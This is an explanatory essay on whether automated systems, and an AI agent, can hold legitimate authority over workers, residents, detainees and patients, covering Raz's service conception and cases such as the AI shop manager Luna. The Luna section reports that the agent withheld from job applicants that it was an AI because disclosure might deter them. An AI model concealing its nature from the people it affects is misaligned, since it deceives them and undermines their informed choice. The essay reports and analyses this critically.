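# Legitimate authority of automated systems over people in institutions

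## What does it mean for a machine to have authority over people in an institution?

Political philosophers have long asked what gives a king, a parliament or an employer the right to tell people what to do, and the same question now arises about software. Employers use automated systems to set shifts and assign work, hospitals use them to ration care, and courts use risk scores to help decide whom to hold before trial. An automated system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, from a fixed scoring rule to an AI agent that works with little human direction. Its operator is the organisation that uses it and can change it or switch it off. The governed are the people bound by its decisions, such as workers, patients, residents, pupils and prisoners.

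Much of the research on these systems asks whether their decisions are fair. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that this work overlooks a question that comes first, which is why the people who control the system are entitled to make such decisions. A statistician who works out the fairest way to score defendants for bail has already assumed that somebody may jail people based on a score. The question that comes first is about authority and legitimacy, and each word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

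An invented case will help to distinguish them. Marsh Lane is a residential care home with forty residents. The company that owns it has installed a system that sets when staff wake each resident, when meals arrive, when visitors may come, and when the doors lock. The system calculates these times each night from records of sleep, falls, medication and staffing. Care assistants wake the residents and serve the food, but the software controls the locks directly. One resident, Mr Dunne, is a retired baker of eighty-three with a bad hip and a clear head. He got up at four all his working life and still likes to be outdoors before it is light. The system schedules him to be woken at 7.30, and the garden door opens at eight. His daughter works late and can only come after nine in the evening, when visiting hours are over. He signed the admission papers from a hospital bed after a fall, and nobody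 mentioned the system to him.

### Power, advice and directives

Power is the ability to affect someone's interests, options or beliefs, whether or not one has the right to do so. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives three examples in *Automatic Authorities*. If Alice breaks Bob's arm, she damages his interests directly. If she threatens to have it broken unless he hands over his firm's secrets, she removes his option of keeping quiet and staying unhurt. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, she influences his beliefs and desires. The lock on the garden door at Marsh Lane is an exercise of power in the same sense, since it removes an option Mr Dunne would otherwise take every morning.

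Practical authority is the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow because the authority gave them. A good reason for using power is not enough to create that standing. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) cites an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone who knocks out people who have a dangerous disease and locks them up to protect the public may be justified, but still has no authority over them. Likewise, there may be excellent reasons to lock the garden door, but those reasons alone don't show that Mr Dunne has a duty to stay in.

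Nor is practical authority the same as expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws the contrast with a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. A directive is an instruction meant to settle what someone does. Advice leaves the hearer free to weigh it and drop it. Most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directive binds because of where it comes from, whatever the merits of the thing it requires. Raz adds that it works as a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being a further item on the scale. Star and Delmas use a speed limit to show this. A driver who treats the limit as binding does not set it beside her own estimate of a safe speed; she stops estimating. The replacement has a limited scope. A manager's order may displace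 an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but it need not displace the fact that the task is dangerous. (When an authority really has this effect is a separate matter, which Raz settled by asking whether obedience helps people act on reasons they already have.)

Software may be unable to issue directives at all. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, reconstruct the usual account of what a directive requires: a relation between the issuer and the people addressed, a capacity to form and communicate prescriptions, an utterance used to try to make someone act or refrain, and an intention that the addressees take it as a special kind of reason. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can produce the utterance, but Rabanos and Spaić argue that they have no intention behind it. Their opening case is from Porto Alegre, Brazil,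 where a councilman revealed in November 2023 that the 35-member city council had adopted an act written entirely by ChatGPT from his 49-word prompt.

Rabanos and Spaić conclude that law can exist without any intention behind its creation. The Porto Alegre case does not quite require that conclusion, because a defender of the usual account can say that the councillors supplied the intention when they voted. Marsh Lane is harder for the defender to explain on nights when no person reads the timetable before it reaches the staff. The company intended the staff to follow whatever the system produced, and perhaps that general intention is enough. If it is, the directive looks more like the company's than the machine's.

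Some of what such a system does involves no directive. If a notice about visiting hours requires Mr Dunne's daughter to leave, she can argue with it or stay put, but she cannot disobey a lock. Lazar borrows the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term for this, "technological management", which means shaping behaviour by making an unwanted act impossible instead of penalising it. No duty to obey is at issue in such cases, but there is still a question of whether anyone may set the lock.

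### Three meanings of "legitimate"

Power is legitimate when its holder is morally entitled to have and use it. Philosophers disagree about what this entitlement involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority distinguishes three answers. The weakest is that the ruler is morally permitted to give and enforce orders, though the people under those orders may have no duty to comply. A second is that the ruler's orders create duties. For example, drivers who had no duty to stay below 55 miles an hour acquire one when the ruler sets that limit. The strongest answer includes both of these and adds that the ruler has a claim-right to rule, meaning a right that corresponds to the duties of the governed.

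Suppose Mr Dunne's daughter breaks the visiting rule by slipping in through the kitchen at half past nine. If the rule is legitimate only in the weakest sense, the staff may turn her out, but she has done nothing wrong by trying. If the rule creates duties, she has done wrong. If there is a claim-right behind it, she has also wronged whoever holds that right. The company could plausibly hold it, but it is much harder to believe that she could wrong the software. Anyone who thinks a machine could have a right to rule, and not merely give orders worth following, has to either accept that she could wrong it or explain why she couldn't.

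Some philosophers take a position in between, holding that legitimate power gives people a duty not to interfere with it but no duty to obey it. The daughter must then leave the lock alone, but she need not go home just because a screen tells her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also records the view, which it traces to Ronald Dworkin, that a state may be permitted to issue commands its citizens are not obliged to follow. On these views, showing that a care home may use a scheduling system does not by itself show that the residents must do what it schedules.

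Good results do not settle whether authority is legitimate either. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and yet unjust. Philip Pettit holds that the reverse is also possible, since a state can bring about a just social order and be illegitimate because it imposed that order in the wrong way. On a view like Pettit's, Marsh Lane might have an admirable timetable that nobody had the right to impose.

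### Belief in a right to rule

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a way that, unlike the meanings above, makes it depend simply on what the governed think. This usage goes back to Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. His narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has only power over them. It would have imperative control if it could give them orders, supervise the results, and expect obedience whatever the orders contained.

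Habit, affection and self-interest all keep people obedient, but Weber thought them too unreliable to sustain a system of rule. Normally, he argued, people also believe that the system is legitimate. He distinguished three pure types of this belief: belief in the legality of rules and of the officials who hold office under them, belief in the sanctity of tradition, and devotion to an exceptional person. The authority of a care-home scheduling system would have to rest mainly on belief in legality. Staff follow the timetable because the company's rules require it, and the company runs the home under rules that staff also accept.

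Weber was classifying these beliefs without endorsing them. He listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a charismatic leader while remarking that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. This didn't matter for Weber's purposes, because the sociologist only needs to know how followers regard their leader. That is a sensible way to study obedience, but it can't show whether the obedience is deserved. We therefore need a separate term, acceptance, for the fact that people believe a power is legitimate.

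People can be wrong to accept an institution's authority. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which were all well regarded until their misconduct came out. They expect worse errors about automated systems because people stop re-examining an institution once it is part of daily life, computation gives an impression of objectivity, and many of the systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them. They still want researchers to measure acceptance, partly because operators depend on public support and campaigners can put pressure on operators by threatening that support.

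The political theorist David Beetham raised a different objection to Weber. In his view, a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, rather than when people believe it is legitimate. By that standard, the residents of Marsh Lane could be wrong about whether their system is legitimate, judged by their own beliefs. They might approve of the timetable and also believe that nobody should decide such things without asking them, but never have connected the two.

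Compliance is even weaker evidence. Forty residents can get up when somebody wakes them without accepting any authority. Weber observed that people may submit out of weakness and helplessness because they have no acceptable alternative, and that a ruler with loyal staff and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy.

### What the power is for, how it works and who holds it

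Even if the system at Marsh Lane does a great deal of good, Lazar thinks its power still needs to be justified, because power of some people over others is open to objection whatever its purpose. It threatens individual freedom, puts the parties in an unequal relation even when the stronger one behaves well, and takes control of the shared terms of life away from those who live under them. Good results might outweigh these objections, but Lazar holds that they are fully resolved only if the power passes three tests, which he calls "what", "how" and "who".

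The "what" test concerns the ends for which someone uses power. The "how" test concerns procedure. Those who govern should treat like cases alike, give decisions that the governed can understand, and be open to review and to dismissal for persistent misconduct. People should also be able to contest a decision, which means challenging it before someone who can change it. The "who" test concerns whether the people exercising the power have the authority to do so within that institution. That authority comes from authorisation, the act or process that gives someone the right to hold a power.

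Lazar illustrates the "who" test with contact-tracing apps in the COVID-19 pandemic. These apps could work well on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but objects that the public health authorities of democracies should have made the decision.

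At Marsh Lane, the system can easily pass some of the tests and fail others. Residents fall less and sleep better, so its ends are acceptable. But when Mr Dunne asks why the garden door opens at eight, no one in the building can tell him. An engineer at the vendor chose how much weight to give preventing falls against walks in the garden, and neither the residents nor any public body gave her that job.

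Stone and Mittelstadt adopt the three tests, but they tie legitimacy to "who", whereas Lazar also discusses procedural legitimacy under "how". They accept that a company that hires and fires lawfully uses a power the law has already legitimated, and that it may need no new entitlement just because a program now does the sorting. They think a new entitlement is needed when the relation of power is new, either because an outside firm gains a say it did not have before or because an existing decision-maker's power changes in kind. A care home operator could reasonably reply that care homes have always set mealtimes, but that reply is a weaker defence for the vendor's engineer.

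### When a system holds power itself

Lazar thinks software is sometimes only an instrument of people's power, but not always. A system that only applies pre-programmed rules may be just a tool, in which case the people subject to it are really subject to whoever put it in place. But a system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it runs at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of those who designed and deployed it. Roughly, he holds that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. He adds that the agency this requires is quite different from moral agency, and that the claim implies nothing about consciousness.

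The argument here depends mostly on "effective control", which is a vague term. Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. The companies that make them can retrain or withdraw them, which looks like control, but no employee steers the individual conversations in which users' beliefs change. Similarly, an employer can dismiss a foreman at any time, yet the foreman still has power over the workers on his shift. The comparison supports Lazar's view, though it also suggests that the system and the company can both hold power. Stone and Mittelstadt, who attribute the power to the people who design, deploy and use these systems, expect several holders of power for any one system. Even if a system does hold power, whether it could have authority is a separate and harder question.

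How much control remains depends on the role that the operator gives the system. Four roles are worth telling apart:

1. As an adviser, the system at Marsh Lane suggests a waking time for each resident, and the care assistant who knows Mr Dunne decides.
2. As an administrator of fixed rules, it carries out what the manager wrote down: breakfast at eight, doors locked from nine at night. It could not do otherwise, and by Lazar's condition the manager has the power.
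3. As a decision-maker under review, it works out the times itself and a manager can change them before or after they take effect.
4. As a decision-maker without review, it works out the times and they simply take effect.

The same software can play all of these roles except perhaps the second, and even there a manager could turn last month's timetable into a fixed rule. Changing the role may take one setting, or no change to the software at all. Suppose the company gives the manager of Marsh Lane two more homes to run. She used to go through the timetable every evening, and now she approves it on her phone. Officially she still reviews it, but if she has stopped reading it, the system has moved to the last role without anyone deciding that it should.

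A system that only advises may also have more power than the word "adviser" suggests. Northpointe's COMPAS program estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and American courts have used its scores in decisions about detention before trial. The judge makes the decision, but Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive can influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, Lazar notes, an individual could have that influence only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this a transfer of power from the state to the firm.

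### Why institutions are a special case

Much of Lazar's material comes from search engines and social media, which people can stop using for a while. Institutions are often harder to leave because people depend on them for wages, treatment or food, and prisoners cannot leave at all. Some institutions also govern a large part of a person's day, which gives their power wide scope in Lazar's terms. He measures power by its scope (the share of a person's life and choices it reaches), its degree (how much it can do to someone) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect).

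Authority has its widest scope in what the sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Asylums* (1961), called a total institution. People in modern societies mostly sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. In a total institution, they do all three in one place under one administration, alongside a large group of others who all get the same treatment. Officials schedule the whole day, and the activities belong to a single plan that supposedly serves the institution's official aims. Locked doors or high walls often mark the boundary. Inside, a small staff manages the large group, and staff members may work an eight-hour shift and then go home.

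Goffman's main examples of total institutions were prisons and mental hospitals, but he also listed barracks, boarding schools, ships, monasteries and homes for the aged. Jones and Fowles (2008), in *Total institutions*, remark that he defined the term more carefully than many of his imitators did. It would be careless to apply it to every workplace, because an algorithm that sets a warehouse worker's shifts does not control the worker's life at home. Goffman thought that every institution has "encompassing tendencies", some to a far greater degree than others.

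Marsh Lane fits most of Goffman's description, except that its residents need not move through the day in batches. Goffman's inmates did so because a small staff could hardly have managed them any other way, whereas software can give each of forty residents a different waking time. This could make life there much less regimented. If the system had a record that Mr Dunne is a baker, it might open the garden for him at four. But the schedule would also reach further into each person's habits than any human administration had time to. Goffman found that patients in the hospital he studied had "free places", where staff exercised less authority than usual and a patient could act independently for a while. A system that runs the locks might leave fewer of these places or create more, depending on how its operator configured it.

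Lazar holds that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it come from them. By that standard, the residents of a care home have a stronger claim to authorise its automated system than the users of a search engine have to authorise its ranking. Yet Goffman classed homes for the aged among institutions for people "felt to be both incapable and harmless", and those who see residents that way are unlikely to seek their authorisation.

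## Where do automated systems already direct people inside institutions?

In real cases, it is often less clear than at Marsh Lane which decisions the software makes. Automated systems have helped to decide what happens to people at a shop in San Francisco, in Amazon's warehouses and delivery fleet, in US immigration detention and in American nursing homes, but people disagree about how much the systems decided.

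### An AI shop manager

Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and turn a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it supervises them through security cameras, email and a phone line.

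Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about twenty interviews by video call with its camera off. The calls lasted five to fifteen minutes, and some applicants got an offer after a single call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that the camera was off, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" But it did not disclose this in the job advertisement because, it explained, doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". If that prediction was right, some people applied who would not have done so had they known that an AI would manage them.

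Thirteen days after opening, Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name about how the shop's work was divided. According to the post, Luna approves orders, consignment deals and changes to staff schedules without prior human approval, and refers broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". The post's answer to whether Luna can fire people is "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly".

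An AI agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence of what they are, and Andon Labs kept more control than the post suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company is the legal employer of all the staff, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. A guardrail program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company's staff, who can intervene by messaging Luna. The company could therefore review Luna's decisions about orders and schedules, though it usually did so afterwards, if at all.

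An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, this broke California labour law. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports only that it may have, since California can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one". Any legal liability fell on Andon Labs, which had not made the schedule.

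### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

Shortly before the first hire, Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had any basic workplace rules. It had none, so Luna wrote a handbook. Under its attendance rule, as reported in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after that to reduced hours or termination. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

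One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when they were working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day they told Luna they would arrive at 10.45, and Luna replied that this was no problem and that ten to eleven was always quiet. They clocked in at 11.08. According to TechFeed's summary, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, saying dismissal was not yet justified because there was "no prior formal step on file". This was a fair reading of the rule, which required a warning before any termination.

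An Andon Labs staff member then told Luna that the lateness had already been discussed offline, and added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Luna reviewed the record and recommended parting ways with the employee, offering a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson later conceded that the staff member had asked "a leading question". The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) takes that admission from Perrigo's Time report, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026).

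The published accounts disagree about those earlier conversations. Mint calls them formal, The Indian Express calls them offline, and TechFeed reports that they included a written warning. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with Luna finding no formal step on file. The disagreement matters because the handbook required a warning before dismissal. Luna moved from a warning to a dismissal because of a human's claim about the past, which Luna's own file did not support.

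People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it. Sometime after the approval, the employee left the shop open and empty during a shift. Luna messaged them to "turn around and come right back now", then recorded that the incident reinforced "the separation already greenlit".

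The Indian Express dates the dismissal to July. Andon Labs announced it on 14 August as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. In the same announcement, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, the company admits that it "had to remind her to act". But the company did more than remind Luna. It raised the matter, supplied the missing fact, hinted at the answer, approved her recommendation and told the employee, so Luna was an adviser on this decision.

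Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Luna's decision had been illegal or unethical, and that it saw no need because the dismissal was warranted. A reviewer who checks only whether a decision is permissible, and not whether it is the best one, leaves the choice among permissible decisions to the system. The employee had the same legal claims against Andon Labs as any other dismissed worker, and could also argue with Luna, which had excused them for months.

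### Would another model have done the same?

Andon Labs replayed the case on seven AI models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four of the models recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. Andon Labs also tested the older GPT-4o after someone on X guessed that it would have kept the employee. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

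Three runs per model on a single case is a small sample, and the replays show little about whether any of these models would have raised the matter unprompted. Luna's other behaviour suggests it would not have. In July, an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged "no issue". Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. Together, the two agents had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

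Hiring the replacement went much the same way. The candidate's file raised several concerns, yet the models recommended the hire in all 21 replays, sometimes treating frequent job changes as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them what the last employee had done, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring. The candidate was rejected only because Andon Labs required one successful reference check.

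Most of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the startup. But some of what the company disclosed is unflattering. The shop's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months, and Petersson blamed this partly on how Luna managed people. An employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, working under "a damn near non-entity".

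So far, Luna has been too lax a manager. Petersson doubts that this will last, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals and be "more ruthless". His own shop offers little evidence yet for this forecast about future models.

### Ratings and dismissals in warehouses and delivery work

Many employers use software for parts of a manager's job, but few let it run a whole workplace. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in the OECD paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The share of firms with at least one software tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These tools include fairly modest ones, such as programs that track working hours, so the figures do not measure how many firms let software dismiss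 workers. More than a quarter of the managers surveyed were concerned about unclear accountability.

Amazon's warehouses are one of the better documented cases. In *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, Lecher (2019) used documents from a labour dispute at a Baltimore warehouse, where Amazon had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for low productivity in about a year. An Amazon lawyer wrote in a letter that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

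Both statements can be true. The software administered fixed quotas that people had chosen, and the dismissal went ahead unless a supervisor stopped it. A supervisor who would never have started proceedings against someone having a bad month may still let them continue, particularly if stopping them means explaining why to a superior.

Drivers for Amazon's Flex programme had even less contact with a manager. They are independent contractors who deliver parcels in their own cars and get their work through an app. Soper (2021) described in *Fired by Bot at Amazon* how software rated drivers on measures such as punctuality and completed deliveries, and ended the contracts of those whose ratings fell too low. Stephen Normandin, a driver in Phoenix, had worked for Flex for almost four years when he learned from an automated email that he had lost the work. He blamed problems outside his control,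 such as locked apartment complexes where he could not leave a parcel.

Normandin could appeal by email, but the replies he got did not engage with his explanation. A driver in his position could then go to arbitration, which cost $200. On Soper's account, the system came close to making decisions without review. Former Amazon managers told Soper that the company knew the software would make mistakes, and judged it cheaper to accept them than to pay people to investigate, as long as replacement drivers were plentiful. Amazon disputed this account and called the drivers' complaints anecdotal. If the former managers are right, Amazon accepted wrongful dismissals partly to save money on review, and the drivers bore most of the harm.

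### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes it can deport, and must decide which of them to hold while their cases proceed. Since about 2013, its officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment for this decision. An officer enters details such as a person's criminal record and family ties. The program estimates how likely the person is to abscond and how dangerous they are, then recommends what to do with them.

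Rosenberg and Levinson reported in the Reuters investigation *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018) that ICE had altered the program in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said officers could still override the program. Using records obtained under freedom of information law, Kate Evans and Robert Koulish showed in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the 2017 change followed earlier revisions that had also favoured detention.

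The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE's New York office in 2020. They alleged that up to June 2017 the office had released about 47% of the people whom the assessment rated as low risk, and about 3% over the following two years. Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction in the case, *Velesaca v. Decker*. He found, after reviewing the evidence, that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the office had stopped making the individual detention decisions that the law required, but this was not a final finding.

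The fall from 47% to 3% does not prove that the software caused the detentions. The new administration had ordered officers to detain more people, and they might have done so with the old version of the program or with none. But the change to the program still matters to who held the power. The program remained officially advisory, since an officer made the decision and a supervisor could change it. Yet because it could not recommend release, it gave officers no help in deciding whether to release someone, and any officer who released a person was on record as having departed from the assessment.

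A detained person could ask an immigration judge to set bond, but the plaintiffs alleged that people in New York waited weeks or months in jail before first seeing a judge. Challenging the risk score would not have helped much either, because someone the program had already rated as low risk had nothing in the score to correct.

### Predicted discharge dates in nursing homes

The nH Predict tool forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of earlier patients. The company behind it, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth Group, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans. These are private insurance plans that the US government funds, mainly for people over 65. When such a plan stops paying for a nursing home, patients have to leave, appeal or pay for the care themselves.

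Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy in a nursing home, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year, until he died. His estate and other patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

They allege that the company used nH Predict to override the judgement of patients' own doctors, and that it knew the tool was unreliable because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, though it is sometimes quoted as the tool's overall error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other refusals is unknown and probably lower. But if the 0.2% figure is roughly right, an insurer could lose almost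 every appeal and still save money on nearly every refusal.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers to plan, and says its staff decide according to Medicare's criteria. But Ross and Herman (2023), citing documents and former employees, reported in the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth managers had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, and later tightened the target to 1%. Employees who missed the target reportedly risked discipline, so a case manager could disagree with the prediction for one patient but would run that risk by disagreeing about many.

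In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go forward. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and had not mentioned software, so a patient might show that the insurer broke its promise without showing that the tool was inaccurate. The ruling did not establish whether nH Predict had decided any patient's coverage, which remains the central factual dispute between the parties.

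### Who decided?

An operator's description of its system is poor evidence of the role the system plays, because the operator may benefit from exaggerating or minimizing that role. Andon Labs, a startup that sells the idea of AI managers, announced that its AI had fired someone, although its staff had steered, approved and delivered the dismissal. UnitedHealth, an insurer in a lawsuit, maintains that its tool decides nothing, despite reports that its employees faced discipline for straying from the predictions. The system's role is clearer from what happens if nobody acts and what happens to employees who disagree with it.

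By the time a supervisor or case manager looked at an individual, the operator had already made the most important choice, often in a setting that the person affected would never see. Amazon chose the quotas, and ICE chose which recommendations its program could make. According to STAT, managers at naviHealth turned a forecast into a target.

Automated systems sometimes dismiss a worker without anyone having decided to. The Conversation describes a worker named Diallo, whose previous manager had failed to renew his contract on a new computer system. Several automated systems then ended his employment, and his managers could neither explain what was happening nor overrule it. The article blames unintelligent software and argues that real AI might have saved him. Diallo still had work to do and managers who wanted him there, so a better program might have recognized that he probably wasn't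 meant to be dismissed. His managers had already recognized this, but the employer had left them no way to stop the process.

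## Does better judgement give a machine the right to direct people?

Diallo's managers knew better than the software that ended his employment. But people who favour automated management usually have in mind software that makes better decisions than anyone in the building. If the system at Marsh Lane did make better decisions about the residents' days than the residents do, would it have a right to direct them?

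The best case for saying yes comes from Joseph Raz, who developed his "service conception" of authority as a theory of law and government. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Roughly, his answer is that an authority is justified when it helps the people under it to do what they already have reason to do. That answer depends on what following the authority achieves, and hardly at all on what sort of thing the authority is, so it suits machines better than most theories do. (Raz does think that we impose duties by expressing an intention to impose them, so an operator may have to issue the directives on the software's behalf.)

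### The service conception

Raz builds the theory from three theses. According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that apply to the people it directs independently of the directive, and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances it covers. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz allows some indirect routes, such as a rule that meets the needs of a bureaucracy, provided the authority acts primarily for reasons that apply to those people. These reasons need not be selfish. A resident who likes loud music at midnight has a reason to turn it down because her neighbour is asleep, even if she is unaware of that reason.

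Under Raz's normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz accepts that there can be other grounds for accepting an authority, such as a wish to identify with a group, but treats them as secondary.

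According to the pre-emption thesis, an authority's directive is a reason that replaces some of the other relevant reasons. Raz compares a directive to a court's judgment, after which the parties may not argue the same case again. The authority was supposed to weigh the considerations on each side, so someone who weighs them again before obeying is reopening the case. She may still disagree with the directive. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma 2007) quotes Raz as holding that what counts for an authority is "not what the subject thinks but how he acts". For example, a resident who takes her bath at ten, as the rota requires, has obeyed it even if she complains that it is idiotic.

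An authority can coordinate people without being wiser than they are. Marsh Lane has one bath hoist and forty residents. Who goes first matters much less than that they don't all arrive together, and a rota prevents that. A different order set by the same authority would have been equally binding. Cyr applies Raz's theses to automated decisions in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, and lists coordination among the benefits of authority, along with the time and energy people save by not deliberating about everything. Software can plainly provide both benefits.

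### A hundred decisions

Mrs Pell has lived at Marsh Lane for two years. Over a few weeks, a hundred decisions about her day come up, each with two options, such as whether to walk before or after lunch, whether to nap, or whether to see a visitor today or tomorrow. Assume that one option is right each time, meaning that it is better supported by the reasons that apply to her. Deciding alone, she gets 70 right, while the system gets 85 right.

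As a compromise, she follows the system except on 20 decisions where she feels sure that it has made a mistake. Each decision has only two options, so either she or the system must be right. The system is right on 14 of the 20 and she is right on 6, so her total is 85 − 14 + 6 = 77. This is better than she would have done alone, but worse than if she had always followed the system.

Each time she overrides the system, she gains a correct decision if she is right and loses one if the system is right, so overriding improves her results only if she is right more than half the times she does it. Feeling sure was a poor guide to whether she would be. This is the argument for treating directives as pre-emptive: if she reconsiders each one and acts on her own conclusion, she loses part of the benefit of having an authority.

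Ten of the hundred decisions concern visitors. Mrs Pell knows that her niece exhausts her and that an old neighbour cheers her up for days, whereas the system has only a record of how long each visit lasted and how she slept afterwards. On these ten, she is right 9 times and the system 5 times. If she decides these herself and follows the system on the other 90, she gets 85 − 5 + 9 = 89 decisions right.

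| What Mrs Pell does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Decides everything herself | 70 |
| Follows the system on everything | 85 |
| Overrides it on 20 decisions where she feels sure | 77 |
| Keeps the 10 decisions about visitors and follows it on the rest | 89 |

So on Raz's account, the system may have authority over Mrs Pell's walks and naps but not over her visitors. Its claim to authority over the remaining 90 decisions is stronger than it looked from the overall totals, because it gets 80 of them right and she gets 61. This doesn't apply to Mr Dunne, who may make better decisions about his own mornings than any system could. Authority of this kind has to be established separately for each person and each kind of decision, so a company can't establish it for a whole building at once. Software could, however, apply these separate limits more easily than a human manager could,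 since it can keep different settings for each resident.

### When deciding matters more than deciding well

Suppose the vendor improves the system until it gets all ten decisions about visitors right. Mrs Pell would then get 90 decisions right by following it on everything, and 89 by making only the decisions about visitors herself. The normal justification thesis therefore favours following the system on everything. Most people would still think she should choose her own visitors, and Raz has a second condition that allows for this.

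The independence condition restricts authority to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself, without the authority's help. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that the condition reflects Raz's view of autonomy, on which people partly define what is valuable for them through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. When Mrs Pell keeps asking her old neighbour back, she is partly making him important to her, and a system that chose for her would remove the choice it was trying to predict.

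How much this matters varies with the person. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The condition is easy to meet for a member who doesn't care about the toys, because she loses nothing by letting the board decide. It may not be met for a member to whom the decision was an important exercise of her autonomy. Similarly, a fixed opening time for the garden door might bind a resident who never goes out but not Mr Dunne.

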